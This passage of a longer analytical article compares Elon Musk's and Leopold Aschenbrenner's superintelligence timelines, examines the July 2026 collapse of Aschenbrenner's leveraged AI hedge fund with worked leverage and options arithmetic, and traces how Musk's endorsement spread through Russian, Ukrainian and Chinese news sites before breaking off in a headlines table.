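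Aschenbrenner accepts some of this. He expects AI to disrupt the AI supply chain first, and he prefers businesses that can earn their money back before that happens. That reply works for a memory-chip maker with two very good years ahead of it, but less well for Anthropic, because his argument depends on the labs keeping their prices high long enough to bring in more than $1 trillion a year.

### What Musk agreed to

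Musk agrees with Aschenbrenner even though Aschenbrenner's letter says Tesla and SpaceX could lose most of their value. According to 虎嗅网, the reason is that AI agents will be able to do everything a chief executive does. In other words, investors pay extra for the two companies partly because they think Musk is hard to replace, and Aschenbrenner thinks he won't be.

Musk has more or less accepted the premise. He told Isaacson that AI will make better decisions than people about everything, which would include running a rocket company. He could still reject the conclusion, because SpaceX would keep its rockets and launch sites whoever ran it. A superintelligent chief executive might make the company worth more, though its competitors could presumably use one too.

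He also has a financial stake in the part he endorsed, through Tesla's humanoid robots and xAI's models. SpaceX also leases about 325,000 AI chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, by Aschenbrenner's figures. Even Musk's view that robots matter more than text models favours Tesla's planned products over OpenAI's current ones. He may be sincere, but his agreement is weak evidence that Aschenbrenner is right.

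His silence about the rest of the letter isn't disagreement, since he was writing a short post and not a review.

| Claim in the letter | What Musk wrote about it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence will far surpass people | Agreed |
| Robots will far surpass people | Agreed |
| Full superintelligence arrives in 2028 | No date, only that exact timing matters enormously for investment decisions |
| Claude automates 95% of Anthropic's research and development by November 2027 | Nothing |
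| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 | Nothing |
| About 400 companies in the S&P 500 lose most of their value | Nothing |
| Tesla and SpaceX could lose most of theirs | Nothing |
| Gold collapses if robots mine asteroids in the early 2030s | Nothing |
| The Mona Lisa is the best long-term asset | Nothing |

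## Whether Musk's own forecasts differ from Aschenbrenner's

InternetUA briefly reports that Fortune said Musk's caveat could be taken as doubt about Aschenbrenner's dates, but it gives no reasons for this interpretation.

The most likely reason is the word "but". In the Ukrainian and Russian translations and in Phoenix's paraphrase, Musk first agrees and then turns to timing with a "but" or a "however". People who say "you're right, but exact timing matters" often mean that the other person has got the timing wrong. But the word would fit equally well if Musk had the fund's bad trades in mind, so it doesn't settle much. Musk's many statements about the same dates are a better test.

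### Musk's dated forecasts

Musk's forecasts seem confusing unless one separates the thresholds they use. An AI could be smarter than any one person without being smarter than all people combined, and neither would mean that robots could do every physical job. "Better than people in all fields" is another threshold, which may or may not include physical work.

| Date | Occasion | Threshold | Deadline |
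|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Interview with Nicolai Tangen on X | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 |
| April 2024 | Same interview | AI smarter than all humans together | April 2029 |
| June 2025 | Talk at Y Combinator | Superintelligence | As soon as 2025 or 2026 |
| January 2026 | Podcast | Robots can do surgeons' jobs and outnumber surgeons | About January 2029 |
| June 2026 | Conversation with Peter Diamandis | AI smarter than all humans together | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 |
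| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | AI smarter than all humans together | About mid-2031 |
| August 2026 | Newspaper column about his views | AI and robots much better than people at every job, mental or physical | Within ten years, so by about 2036 |
| August 2026 | X post | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Russian news report | AI better than people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

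Only the first of these deadlines has passed. The Y Combinator one runs out at the end of this month.

### Smarter than any one person

In April 2024 Musk told Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Fortune (2024), citing the Financial Times, said this moved up his earlier forecast, which СИА gives as AGI by 2029.

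AI had not reached this level by the deadline, at least if "smarter than any one human" means smarter than the cleverest people at most things. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but some of the teenage contestants scored higher. At the end of that year, no AI could do most office jobs without supervision.

"Smarter" is vague enough that a defender of Musk's forecast could claim it came true. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-5 was already smarter than he is, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. But Altman was only estimating how the model compared with himself, and Musk forecast AI smarter than anyone alive.

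Musk doesn't seem to think his earlier forecast that AI would surpass everybody came true. On 19 October 2026, nearly ten months after the date by which he had expected this, Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026) reported his view that AI *will* surpass the abilities of most people and might replace him too.

Musk had called his original forecast a guess and qualified it with "probably". According to Aschenbrenner, AI has since solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so in mathematics Musk was perhaps only a year too early. Most people in April 2024 would have expected him to be off by much more.

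Musk's Y Combinator forecast is harder to score because the result depends on what he means by superintelligence. It will almost certainly prove wrong under the usual definition, since even Aschenbrenner doesn't expect full superintelligence before 2028. But Musk announced on 22 November, more than a month before the forecast's deadline, that superintelligence had arrived, so by his own account the forecast came true.

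He was already using the word loosely by then. Vedomosti's *Маск призвал называть ИИ суперинтеллектом* (2026) reported on 4 October that he was urging people to call AI "superintelligence". If that is simply his name for AI, his agreement with Aschenbrenner amounts to saying that AI and robots will far surpass people, which is how several headlines described the post anyway. That would still be a very large claim, but his use of Aschenbrenner's word would not show whether he accepts Aschenbrenner's schedule.

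### Smarter than everyone together

The second half of the April 2024 forecast makes more sense in СИА's version, in which AI surpasses all people taken together. Fortune paraphrased it as AI being smarter than every human on earth within five years, which is easy to misread as each human separately. That reading would add nothing to the first half of the forecast, since an AI smarter than any one human is already smarter than each of them.

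Musk has repeated this forecast at least twice since. In June 2026, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that it would take four to five years, InternetUA reported. In July, he told The Economist that it would take about five. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* dates the publication of that interview to 23 July. According to Népszava, the total Musk had in mind included knowledge, behaviour, culture and anything else that belongs to human intelligence.

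Between April 2024 and July 2026, Musk's deadline moved from April 2029 to about July 2031. It slipped by about 27 months in 27 months, so it remained about five years away. The slip may be a bit smaller than it looks, because "within five years" is an upper limit and "about five years" is a central estimate. But AI progressed very fast over that period, and someone updating the date carefully would presumably have brought it closer.

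Only the July forecast seems to put Musk's date well after Aschenbrenner's, at 2031 rather than 2028. Some reports exaggerate the gap. 赵颖 (2026), in *马斯克最新访谈*, an account of the interview for the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports Musk as saying that AI's intelligence may exceed humans' in about five years. A reader who saw only that sentence would conclude that Musk expects human-level AI in 2031, three years after Aschenbrenner expects full superintelligence. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Elon Musk on AI*, a summary of the video on an American web forum, includes the detail missing from that sentence, that Musk was referring to the *sum* of human intelligence.

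Some rough arithmetic shows that the two dates can both be right. Suppose that an AI as good as the best people at all intellectual work arrives in 2028, and that there is enough computing power to run ten million copies, each doing the work of one person. Matching eight billion people would take 800 times as many. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, as it has recently by Aschenbrenner's estimate, that takes

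log₁₀(800) ≈ 2.9 years

which ends at about 2031. The ten million is a guess, and starting with a hundred million copies would cut the wait to under two years. It is also far from clear that intelligence adds up in this way. (Eight billion people can't all think about the same problem, and most of them would be no help with the Riemann hypothesis.) Still, somebody could expect superintelligence in 2028 and something smarter than humanity as a whole in 2031 without contradicting himself, so the July interview is weak evidence that Musk thinks 2028 is too early.

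### Better in all fields

Musk's September forecast is the closest to Aschenbrenner's. Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Musk's view that AI will surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest. He must have meant some time during 2028, since "by 2028", read strictly, is the same deadline as the end of 2027.

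"All fields" probably means all fields of intellectual work. In late August Musk had predicted that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027, and Jin's subheading is about how quickly developers are releasing new AI models. If he had also meant physical jobs such as bricklaying and nursing, he would have contradicted the ten-year forecast he reportedly made for them in August. But he may have been careless, and "all fields" taken literally is a bolder forecast than any Aschenbrenner makes for 2028.

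On either interpretation, Musk's forecast is at least as early as Aschenbrenner's. By the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner expects there to be automated AI researchers better than any human, and Musk expects AI to be better than humans at everything digital. Aschenbrenner then allows up to another year for full superintelligence, which is also Musk's latest estimate.

Musk's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts now roughly match, though Musk's used to be earlier. In April 2024, Musk expected AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Two months later, Aschenbrenner's essay forecast AGI by 2027 and superintelligence before the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner has since narrowed his range but stayed within it, while Musk has moved his dates later. It would be strange for Musk to start complaining that Aschenbrenner was too early now that they predict the same year.

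Altman is the cautious one by this standard, although his date of 2030 for AI surpassing human intelligence would have seemed wild to most people a few years ago.

### Robots

Musk's dates for robots give Fortune's reading more support. In January 2026 he predicted that within three years robots would be able to do surgeons' work and would outnumber human surgeons, according to Fortune's *Robot surgeons, jobless immortal humans, and worthless pensions* (2026). The world has over a million surgeons, so his forecast would require more than a million robots able to operate on people, and hospitals willing to use them, by early 2029.

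That would be about a year after Aschenbrenner's "ChatGPT moment" for robots in late 2027, and Musk's forecast is if anything the more aggressive of the two. However, Tesla wants to sell humanoid robots, and Fortune warned in 2024 that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. It cited the self-driving Teslas he had been promising for years.

His broader forecast for physical work is much later. A photo caption in Robertson's Irish Times column, *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct* (2026), gives his claim that within ten years an AI and robotics system will be able to do any job, mental or physical, much better than any human. He made a similar forecast in an interview with The Economist. InternetUA's *The Economist розкритикував прогнози Маска про ШІ* (2026), which summarises the magazine's editorial on the interview, reports that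 he expects AI to surpass the human mind within the next decade and AI-controlled robots to dominate the physical world. The editorial conceded that his dates might be too optimistic.

2036 is hard to compare with Aschenbrenner's schedule, because a ChatGPT moment is when a technology becomes useful to lots of people, and surpassing everyone comes later. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Musk expects AI to be superhuman at everything digital about five years after that. If robots took as long, counting from late 2027, they would outdo everyone at physical work by the end of 2032. Aschenbrenner would probably expect it sooner, since he thinks superintelligence will speed robots up. "Within ten years" is an upper limit, so the gap between the two men's forecasts could be more than four years or close to zero.

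If Musk doubts any of Aschenbrenner's dates, he most likely doubts the ones for robots. He has more experience than Aschenbrenner with how long it takes to manufacture machines, and he has missed production dates that he announced himself. His post also mentions robots alongside superintelligence, so a caveat about timing could apply mainly to robots.

The caveat is about investment decisions, but by Phoenix's account the fund's main bets are on Anthropic, memory chips and computing power sold at spot prices. Those bets depend on demand for AI over the next year or two, so it would make little difference to them whether robots can do every physical job in 2032 or in 2036.

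### What doubt would mean

If Musk doubts Aschenbrenner's dates, he could just as well think they are too late as too early. His recent forecasts for superintelligence slightly support the first reading. In late August and September, his main date was the end of 2027, and 2028 was the latest he allowed.

Musk may instead doubt that anyone, including himself, can date superintelligence to a particular year. This milder reading fits his record better. He wrote about *exact* timing, he has gotten timing wrong before, and even his September forecast leaves a whole year open. If this reading is right, he has no rival date in mind, and Fortune is right that the caveat expresses doubt, but only in the sense that he wouldn't stake a fund on 2028.

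### How much one post can show

Bayes' rule is useful here, because it separates what the post adds from what we should have thought already. Let D be the hypothesis that Musk thinks 2028 is too early for superintelligence. Then

odds of D after the post = odds of D before the post × P(post | D) / P(post | not D)

Given Musk's September forecast, starting odds of 1 to 4 for D, or 20%, seem generous. If he were twice as likely to write such a post when he had doubts as when he had none, the odds would rise to 1 to 2, or 33%. They would be even if he were four times as likely.

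Doubts about 2028 probably didn't make Musk much more likely to write the post, since the fund's losses were in the news and he might have remarked on timing anyway. If doubts made the post only 1.2 times as likely, the probability that he had them would rise from 20% to about 23%. These numbers are all invented, and someone who thinks Musk had changed his mind since September would start with a different probability. But Fortune's reading needs either a higher starting probability or a better reason than the word "but" to think that Musk wouldn't have written the post without doubts.

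The calculation also treats a belief as a yes or no, but Musk could think superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 20% chance of not arriving before 2032. He would then sincerely agree with Aschenbrenner's date in one conversation and warn about it in the next. He rarely attaches probabilities to his dates, so listeners have to guess how firmly he holds them.

A public post doesn't necessarily show what someone believes. Musk sells AI, wants to sell robots and likes to argue. According to InternetUA's summary of the Economist editorial, he says he can go from delight to horror about AI within a single day. The magazine also noted that he predicts money, including his own fortune, will mean nothing, but acts as if he doesn't expect this.

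Musk's business decisions may be better evidence of what he expects than his posts. If he were sure that superintelligence was a year or two away, he might be expected to keep all his chips for his own lab's effort to build it. But SpaceX rents a great many of its chips to Anthropic, though Musk may simply have thought the price was good.

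## Why timing matters to an investor who is right about AI

If Musk meant trading, his caveat describes what happened to Aschenbrenner's fund in July 2026. Its shares in chip and data-centre companies fell sharply, its lenders wanted more collateral, and within days it had to sell most of its listed investments, even though Aschenbrenner hadn't changed his mind about superintelligence.

### The collapse of July 2026

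At the end of June the fund was up 439% for the year, according to Kim (2026). Its assets peaked at about $45 billion in early July, according to Son's CNBC report *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (2026). About two-thirds of its holdings were bets on listed companies, and much of the money for those bets was borrowed.

Reports put the fund's leverage at up to 400%, but what that figure means depends on how leverage is measured. The US Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Fund Monitor* lists several measures, including the ratio of a fund's gross assets to its net assets. On that measure, 400% means $4 of investments for every $1 of the investors' own money, with the other $3 borrowed. Stanciuc (2026) seems to read the figure this way in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, since she describes the leverage as roughly four-to-one.

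But people also quote leverage as total exposure, which adds the value of the shares a fund owns to the value of those it has sold short (borrowed and sold, hoping to buy them back for less). A fund that owns $2.50 of shares and is short $1.50 for every dollar of its own also has exposure of 400%, but if all shares fall together it is much safer than a fund that owns $4 of shares for every dollar of its own.

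The fund's 67% loss suggests that it did not hold $4 of AI shares for every $1 of its own money throughout July. Four of its largest holdings at the end of March were Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, and each fell more than 35% in July, according to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026). At four-to-one, a 35% fall would have wiped out the fund's own money and left it in debt. The 400% figure probably applied only to the listed investments, included the short positions, or came down as the fund sold.

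The fund's short positions, which should have offset some of its losses, added to them. It had bet against software companies such as Adobe, and those bets lost heavily while its AI shares were falling. A fund with $2.50 of shares and $1.50 of shorts for every $1 of its own money would lose about 78% of that money if the shares it owned fell 25% and the ones it had shorted rose 10%. 晓静 adds that the fund was also short Micron, but that position didn't make up for the losses elsewhere.

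Kim writes that Aschenbrenner sent investors a letter about the fund's troubles on Friday 24 July. Over the next three trading days, many of the fund's top positions dropped again, several by 30% or more. The Financial Times reported the losses late on Wednesday. By Thursday morning, the fund's prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds, were trying to find buyers for its positions before the market opened. The fund was also offering stakes in private companies, including Anthropic.

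A fund in this position can't keep it secret. Pirrong (2026) argues in *A Story as Old as Time* that other traders sold the shares they expected the fund to sell, pushing prices down further before it could get out. Aschenbrenner told investors much the same, comparing it to a bank run. According to 虎嗅网, which cites The New York Times and Reuters, US regulators later subpoenaed four large banks about the timing of trades. The inquiry was at an early stage and nobody had been accused of wrongdoing.

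Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund, then bought most of the listed portfolio at a discount that Pirrong puts at about 10%. Having a single buyer probably prevented something worse, such as what happened when the investment firm Archegos failed in 2021. Its lenders agreed to sell its shares in an orderly way, but one sold early and the others rushed to follow.

The shares rose after Citadel bought them. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, calls the rally understandable because a forced seller had left the market. 虎嗅网 reports a rise of 15% to 29%, but it also says the rally followed the US Federal Reserve's decision to hold interest rates. Pirrong writes that markets fell on that decision, before the sale, so 虎嗅网's figure may not be reliable either.

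Citadel's flagship fund gained 6% in July and its equities fund 14.2%, according to Herbst-Bayliss and Mackenzie of Reuters. Hedgeweek (2026) attributes part of the flagship's gain to the discounted shares. Aschenbrenner and Griffin owned the same shares within hours of each other, but Aschenbrenner took a historic loss on them and Griffin made money, without either having to learn anything new about AI in between.

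### Down 65% and up 88.5%

The fund lost 67% in July and 65% in the third quarter as a whole, so it must have gained about 6% over August and September. It could still be up 88.5% for the year because it had made so much before July. If $1 invested in January was worth $1.885 after a fall of 65%, it had been worth

1.885 / 0.35 ≈ 5.39

before the fall, which is a gain of about 439%.

An investor's return depended heavily on when they joined. The table combines the results for the year with the quarterly returns for 2025 that Varun lists.

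| $100 invested at the start of | Value on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | about $653 |
| July 2025 | about $391 |
| October 2025 | about $294 |
| January 2026 | about $189 |
| July 2026 | $35 |

An investor who joined in July would need a gain of about 186% to recover their losses, even if they agreed with everything in the 2024 essay.

The dollar figures are less consistent than the percentages. Son reports that the fund's holdings fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion, but a 67% loss on $45 billion would have left about $15 billion. Faber called it a $24 billion fund, and a 67% loss on that would have left about $8 billion. A fund that started the year with a little over $4 billion and gained 439% would have had more than $22 billion by the end of June, unless investors added a lot of new money. The $45 billion may therefore include new or borrowed money, so the $35 billion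 loss that Varun mentions is somewhat uncertain.

### Leverage

Suppose an investor with $25 borrows $75 and buys $100 of shares, which is four times exposure. If the shares fall 25%, they are worth $75, all of which is owed to the lender. The investor has nothing left and gains nothing if the shares later rise tenfold. Someone who bought $25 of the same shares without borrowing would have $18.75 after the fall and $187.50 after the rise.

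In practice the lender acts before the investor's money runs out. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $90 and the investor's part is $15, so exposure has risen from four times the investor's money to six times without any new borrowing. To get back to four times, the investor can hold only $60 of shares and has to sell $30, a third of what is left. For a large fund, selling a third of a position pushes the price down, which raises its leverage again. A forced sale of the original $100 of shares at a 10% discount would also cost $10, or 40% of the investor's own money.

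All this can happen to an investor who is right about the long run. It is less obvious that borrowing too much can ruin someone who is right about the *average* return every year. If an investor keeps leverage constant at L, the typical growth rate of their money is roughly

Lm − L²s²/2

where m is the average yearly return on the shares and s is their volatility, a measure of how much returns vary from year to year. Leverage multiplies the return by L but the damage from volatility by L². Suppose AI shares return 40% a year on average, with volatility of 60%, and ignore interest.

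| Exposure | Typical result per year |
|---|---|
| 1 times | +25% |
| 2 times | +8% |
| 4 times | −72% |

The best exposure in this example is m/s², or about 1.1 times, which requires little borrowing. Exposure of four times would be best only for an investor who expected the shares to return an average of 144% a year.

An investor who is sure that superintelligence arrives in 2028 might well expect something like that. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, made a related point about the collapse in August. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) summarises his view as being that the problem was the effect of conviction on the size of the bet, not the bet on AI itself. Being too sure of a forecast, even by a few years, can turn a sensible position into one that a bad month wipes out.

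### Delay

If the investor borrows nothing and the shares rise tenfold in n years, the yearly return is 10^(1/n) − 1.

| Years until the tenfold gain | Return per year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 216% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 26% |

Waiting ten years instead of two makes the return much worse, but 26% a year is still excellent. So delay alone is not much of a threat to someone who invests their own money, has no debts and is right in the end.

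Timing is a bigger threat to someone who invests other people's money. The shares are unlikely to rise by 26% every year. They could do nothing for eight years and then go up tenfold in two, and after those first eight years a client would see a manager with a strange theory and no profits.

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains how a manager who knows that the market has mispriced something can still lose money if the mispricing gets worse before it gets better. Clients can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement, so they withdraw their money after losses. The manager then has to sell when the investment is at its most attractive.

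Lenders can force an investor to sell much faster than clients can. Aschenbrenner wrote in his letter of 30 July that the fundamentals behind his investments had kept getting stronger while their prices fell (Sen and Saini, 2026). If so, the shares were a better buy at the end of July, when he had to sell them, than at the beginning.

The fund kept its private holdings, mostly Anthropic, which were the hardest part of the portfolio to borrow against. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* suggests that selling the listed shares to Citadel allowed the fund to keep the private ones, and that banks are in any case unlikely to lend against shares that don't trade.

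### Expiry

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share costs $100, and an option to buy it for $120 at any time up to January 2028 costs $10. If the share reaches $400 in December 2027, the option is worth $280, or 28 times what the investor paid. If the share is still at $110 when the option expires and reaches $400 in June 2028, the option pays nothing. An investor who bought the share instead would have quadrupled their money in either case.

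Buying options gives an investor leverage without borrowing. An investor who has paid for an option in full faces no margin calls on it and can lose no more than its price. But options are also the clearest example of Musk's caveat, because the investor has to be right before they expire.

The fund still owns a lot of them. According to Phoenix, the three largest positions in the fund's filing for 30 September were $440.7 million of shares in Sharon AI, $389.2 million of call options on Bloom Energy and $332.6 million of call options on Nebius. The filing totalled $1.58 billion, by 晓静's figure, so the two option positions made up about 46% of it.

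That percentage overstates the risk, because US filings value options by the shares they cover, not by what the fund paid for them. The filings also omit expiry dates, even though a Nebius option that lapses in 2029 is a very different bet from one that lapses in March.

The fund had also used options to bet on falling prices. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), a breakdown of its filing for the end of March, lists $8.46 billion of new put options, which gain when a share falls, on nearly every major AI chip company. The fund needed those puts in July, but the accounts of the collapse describe failed short positions instead. It had probably sold most of the puts by then or let them lapse, which would mean it had protected itself against such a fall a few months too early.

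### Whether the fund can now survive being wrong

Aschenbrenner has accepted part of the criticism. Varun quotes him as saying that the fund was arrogant towards East Coast investors but that "the market humbled us." According to Dina, the fund has stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and begun looking for an experienced chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner sums up the new policy as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". The fund has also hired a chief compliance officer and is not taking new investors for now.

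If Musk's post is about trading, having no loans is a good answer to the main problem, because a fund without loans can't get a margin call. If its shares fall by 67% again, it can hold them and wait, which it couldn't do in July.

The phrase "even if we are totally wrong" applies only to the fund's survival, though. If AI shares fell 90% and stayed there, the fund would still exist, but its investors would have lost nearly everything. Its options can also expire worthless. Clients can leave too, and how much that matters depends on how long they have agreed to keep their money in.

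Some of the companies the fund has invested in have large obligations. Phoenix mentions that Anthropic has committed to buy about $900 billion of computing power, which is about 11 years of revenue at October's annualised rate of $81 billion. Aschenbrenner isn't worried, since he expects revenue to grow enormously by the end of 2027. But if that growth came three years late, Anthropic would have to renegotiate or raise a lot of money, and the fund could lose heavily on its largest private investment even with no debts.

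Without short selling, the fund has less protection if all AI shares fall, and it can't profit directly if most of the S&P 500 collapses as the letter predicts. The decision to give it up is still sensible, because someone who shorts a share at $100 may have to close the position at $200 if the price doubles before falling to zero. The fund had just had a similar experience shorting Adobe.

The promise is also not permanent. Aschenbrenner expects to short shares again one day and may borrow again, though less than before. He had told investors in July that the fund must always be able to "take a loss and fight another day". Within about a week of the sale to Citadel, it had made a new $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc. The bet wasn't reckless in itself, since the fund had about $10 billion left. The promise will be tested more after another very good year, when borrowing looks safe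 again.

If Musk's post is about when superintelligence will arrive, none of this answers him. Aschenbrenner has made a late arrival less dangerous for the fund, but he still expects full superintelligence in 2028.

### Baker on competition between the labs

An investor could get the date exactly right, borrow nothing and still make no money, because somebody else might get the profits. The investor Gavin Baker points out that the fund's bets on Anthropic, memory chips and spot computing power all depend on a few leading labs keeping their prices high. If competition gets tougher, the price of AI could fall close to what it costs to provide.

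According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner puts Anthropic's gross margin on running its models at 86%, so the company spends about 14 cents to deliver each dollar of sales. If rivals forced prices down to that cost, the usage that brings in $81 billion a year today would bring in about $11 billion. Customers would presumably use much more AI at those prices, but Anthropic wouldn't profit from the extra use, and it would still have to pay for training.

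Aschenbrenner replies that labs are like jet engine makers, while the companies that build products on their models are like airlines. Airlines compete away each other's profits, but very few companies can make a jet engine. He accepts that old models get cheap, but argues that each new one can do work no earlier model could, and that the lab can charge a high price for that work.

The argument is reasonable as long as one lab's newest model is clearly better than the others'. It is weaker if several are about equally good, because customers can switch models far more easily than an airline can switch engines. Engine makers also often sell engines for little or no profit and make their money from decades of maintenance, and AI labs have no obvious equivalent.

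Baker's objection seems strongest for Anthropic. It is also strong for spot computing power, because Aschenbrenner's forecast requires labs to pay far more for it than they do now. The objection is less clear for memory chips, since cheap AI might lead people to use more AI, which would increase demand for memory.

### The price of renting a chip

That forecast is easy to compare with the market because computing power trades at published prices. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, is still a common benchmark.

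| Measure | Price |
|---|---|
| H100, actual transactions, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 an hour |
| H100, median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 an hour |
| H100, Ornn spot price, 25 November 2026 | $3.10 an hour |
| H100, Polymarket traders' price for December 2028 | $2.16 an hour |
| H100, Aschenbrenner's eventual forecast | Hundreds of dollars an hour |
| Spot computing power in 2029, market expectation | $1.66 per kilowatt-hour |
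| Spot computing power in 2029, Aschenbrenner's forecast | $26 per kilowatt-hour |

The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the other H100 figures come from Phoenix, and the prices per kilowatt-hour come from 晓静. Aschenbrenner also writes that short-term H100 rents have already passed $5 an hour, well above every current price in the table. He may be referring to a different kind of contract.

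His forecast for 2029 is nearly 16 times the market's. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses about 1.4 kilowatts, $26 per kilowatt-hour is about $36 an hour, or 17 times the Polymarket price. The two comparisons therefore give roughly the same gap. However, newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an old H100 would probably earn less. "Hundreds of dollars an hour" is much higher, and Phoenix gives no date for it.

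Data-centre companies also charge lower rates for longer contracts, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt, or about $4.60 per kilowatt-hour. Five-year contracts bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year per megawatt, or about $1.10 to $2.10 per kilowatt-hour.

Computing power is therefore scarce now, as Aschenbrenner says, but its owners are willing to sell five years of it for less than half the current price. They wouldn't do that if they expected a price of $26 in 2029. Part of the discount exists because a long contract lets a data-centre company borrow more cheaply to build, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of ten.

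Aschenbrenner thinks the market is pricing AI chips on the wrong basis. He estimates that an H100 is roughly equivalent to a human brain, so its rent should eventually reflect the value of the work it can do rather than the cost of the hardware. This could be right while chips are very scarce. But prices usually depend on the cost of supplying a bit more of something, not on what it replaces. A kilowatt-hour of electricity does more mechanical work than a labourer can manage in a day, and an American household pays around 20 cents for it.

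His own forecasts make lasting scarcity harder to believe. If algorithms keep getting about three times as efficient each year, the same work needs a third of the chips a year later. And if robots start building chip factories after 2028, the supply of chips should grow much faster. For rents to reach hundreds of dollars, demand has to grow faster than both efficiency and chip supply for years.

### Interest rates

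Superintelligence could also hurt shares by raising interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer soon or to kill them. Either belief, if common, should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon.

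A standard formula for the growth case is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how much people prefer having things now, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 20% gives 21%.

At a discount rate of 3%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $74 today. At 21%, it is worth about $15. So if the rate rose from 3% to 21%, a company whose profits in ten years were five times as high as expected would be worth about the same as before, and its shareholders would have gained nothing from being right. Companies that earn their money early do much better, which supports Aschenbrenner's preference for investments that pay back within a couple of years.

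Aschenbrenner expects bonds to crash, as they would if interest rates rose. An investor could bet against bonds without having to guess which companies will win. But that bet costs money while rates stay low, and rates may not rise until most other investors agree that superintelligence is close.

The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as a sign of how differently Silicon Valley and Wall Street now see the future. Aschenbrenner writes that within a year either the fund or the market will be very embarrassed. He may be too confident that only one of them will be. If superintelligence came on schedule but competition made it cheap, Wall Street would have been wrong about AI and the fund would still have lost money.

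## How the post was reported in four languages

Most of the Russian and Ukrainian coverage left out the fact that Aschenbrenner's fund had just lost 65%, an obvious explanation for Musk's remark about timing. Vesti, Life.ru, СИА and InternetUA don't mention the loss, and neither does the Belarusian opposition site Charter97 (2026) in *Маск сделал смелый прогноз по роботам и ИИ*. Their readers learned that a hedge fund founder had made some startling predictions and that Musk agreed with him, apart from a comment about investment timing that seems unexplained.

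### From Business Insider to Siberia

Most of these reports go back to one English article. On 29 November Business Insider collected reactions to the letter, including Musk's, and other news sites passed its account along two main routes:

- Business Insider → RBC in Moscow → СИА, and probably also Vesti and then Life.ru
- Business Insider → NV in Kyiv → InternetUA, and probably also Charter97

The Chinese outlet Sina Finance (新浪财经) almost certainly published its report before Business Insider did. The report from Phoenix, also a Chinese outlet, cites no source for Musk's words and describes a joke that the other reports don't mention.

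СИА credits RBC and InternetUA credits NV, so those links are certain. The rest of the chain depends on comparing times and wording.

СИА links to RBC's article, and the web address contains a clue to when RBC wrote it. The address includes a 24-character identifier of a common type, whose first eight characters record the time. They give 01:36 Moscow time on 30 November, more than six hours ahead of Vesti. The method seems to work, since the same calculation for Life.ru's article gives 08:56, four minutes before Life.ru published it.

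Vesti names only X as its source, but its quotation from Musk matches the words СИА took from RBC, including eight consecutive words in the caveat. Two people translating separately would be unlikely to produce the same wording. X's automatic translation could, but it would presumably have kept the sine wave, which neither version includes. Vesti most likely took the quotation from RBC or from a site that had copied RBC.

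Life.ru also names only X. It published an hour after Vesti, and both articles open by saying that AI and robots will surpass people "в перспективе" (in the long run) in all kinds of activity. Both then use nearly the same sentence to say that Musk agrees with the assessment of the potential of AI and robotics. Life.ru probably rewrote Vesti's article, though both could have rewritten a third one.

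RuNews24 (2026) published *Илон Маск: Роботы и ИИ обойдут людей* at 05:49, a few hours after RBC. RuNews24 may also have used RBC as a source, since its summary mentions sceptics in the industry and СИА's item, which came from RBC, quotes two such sceptics. RuNews24's headline and summary name no source.

Charter97's Russian article, published on 1 December, credits Business Insider but is almost certainly a reworking of InternetUA's Ukrainian article from the day before. Both articles split Musk's quotation into the same two sentences, relay the same comment by Fortune, and list the same four people reacting to the letter, in the same order.

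### The headlines

| Report | Date | Headline, in English | Source credited | Timing caveat | Joke | Reactions to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 新浪财经 | 29 Nov | Musk: Leopold is right, all human activities will be far surpassed by superintelligence and robots | None | In the newsflash, but cut off in the page title | No | None |
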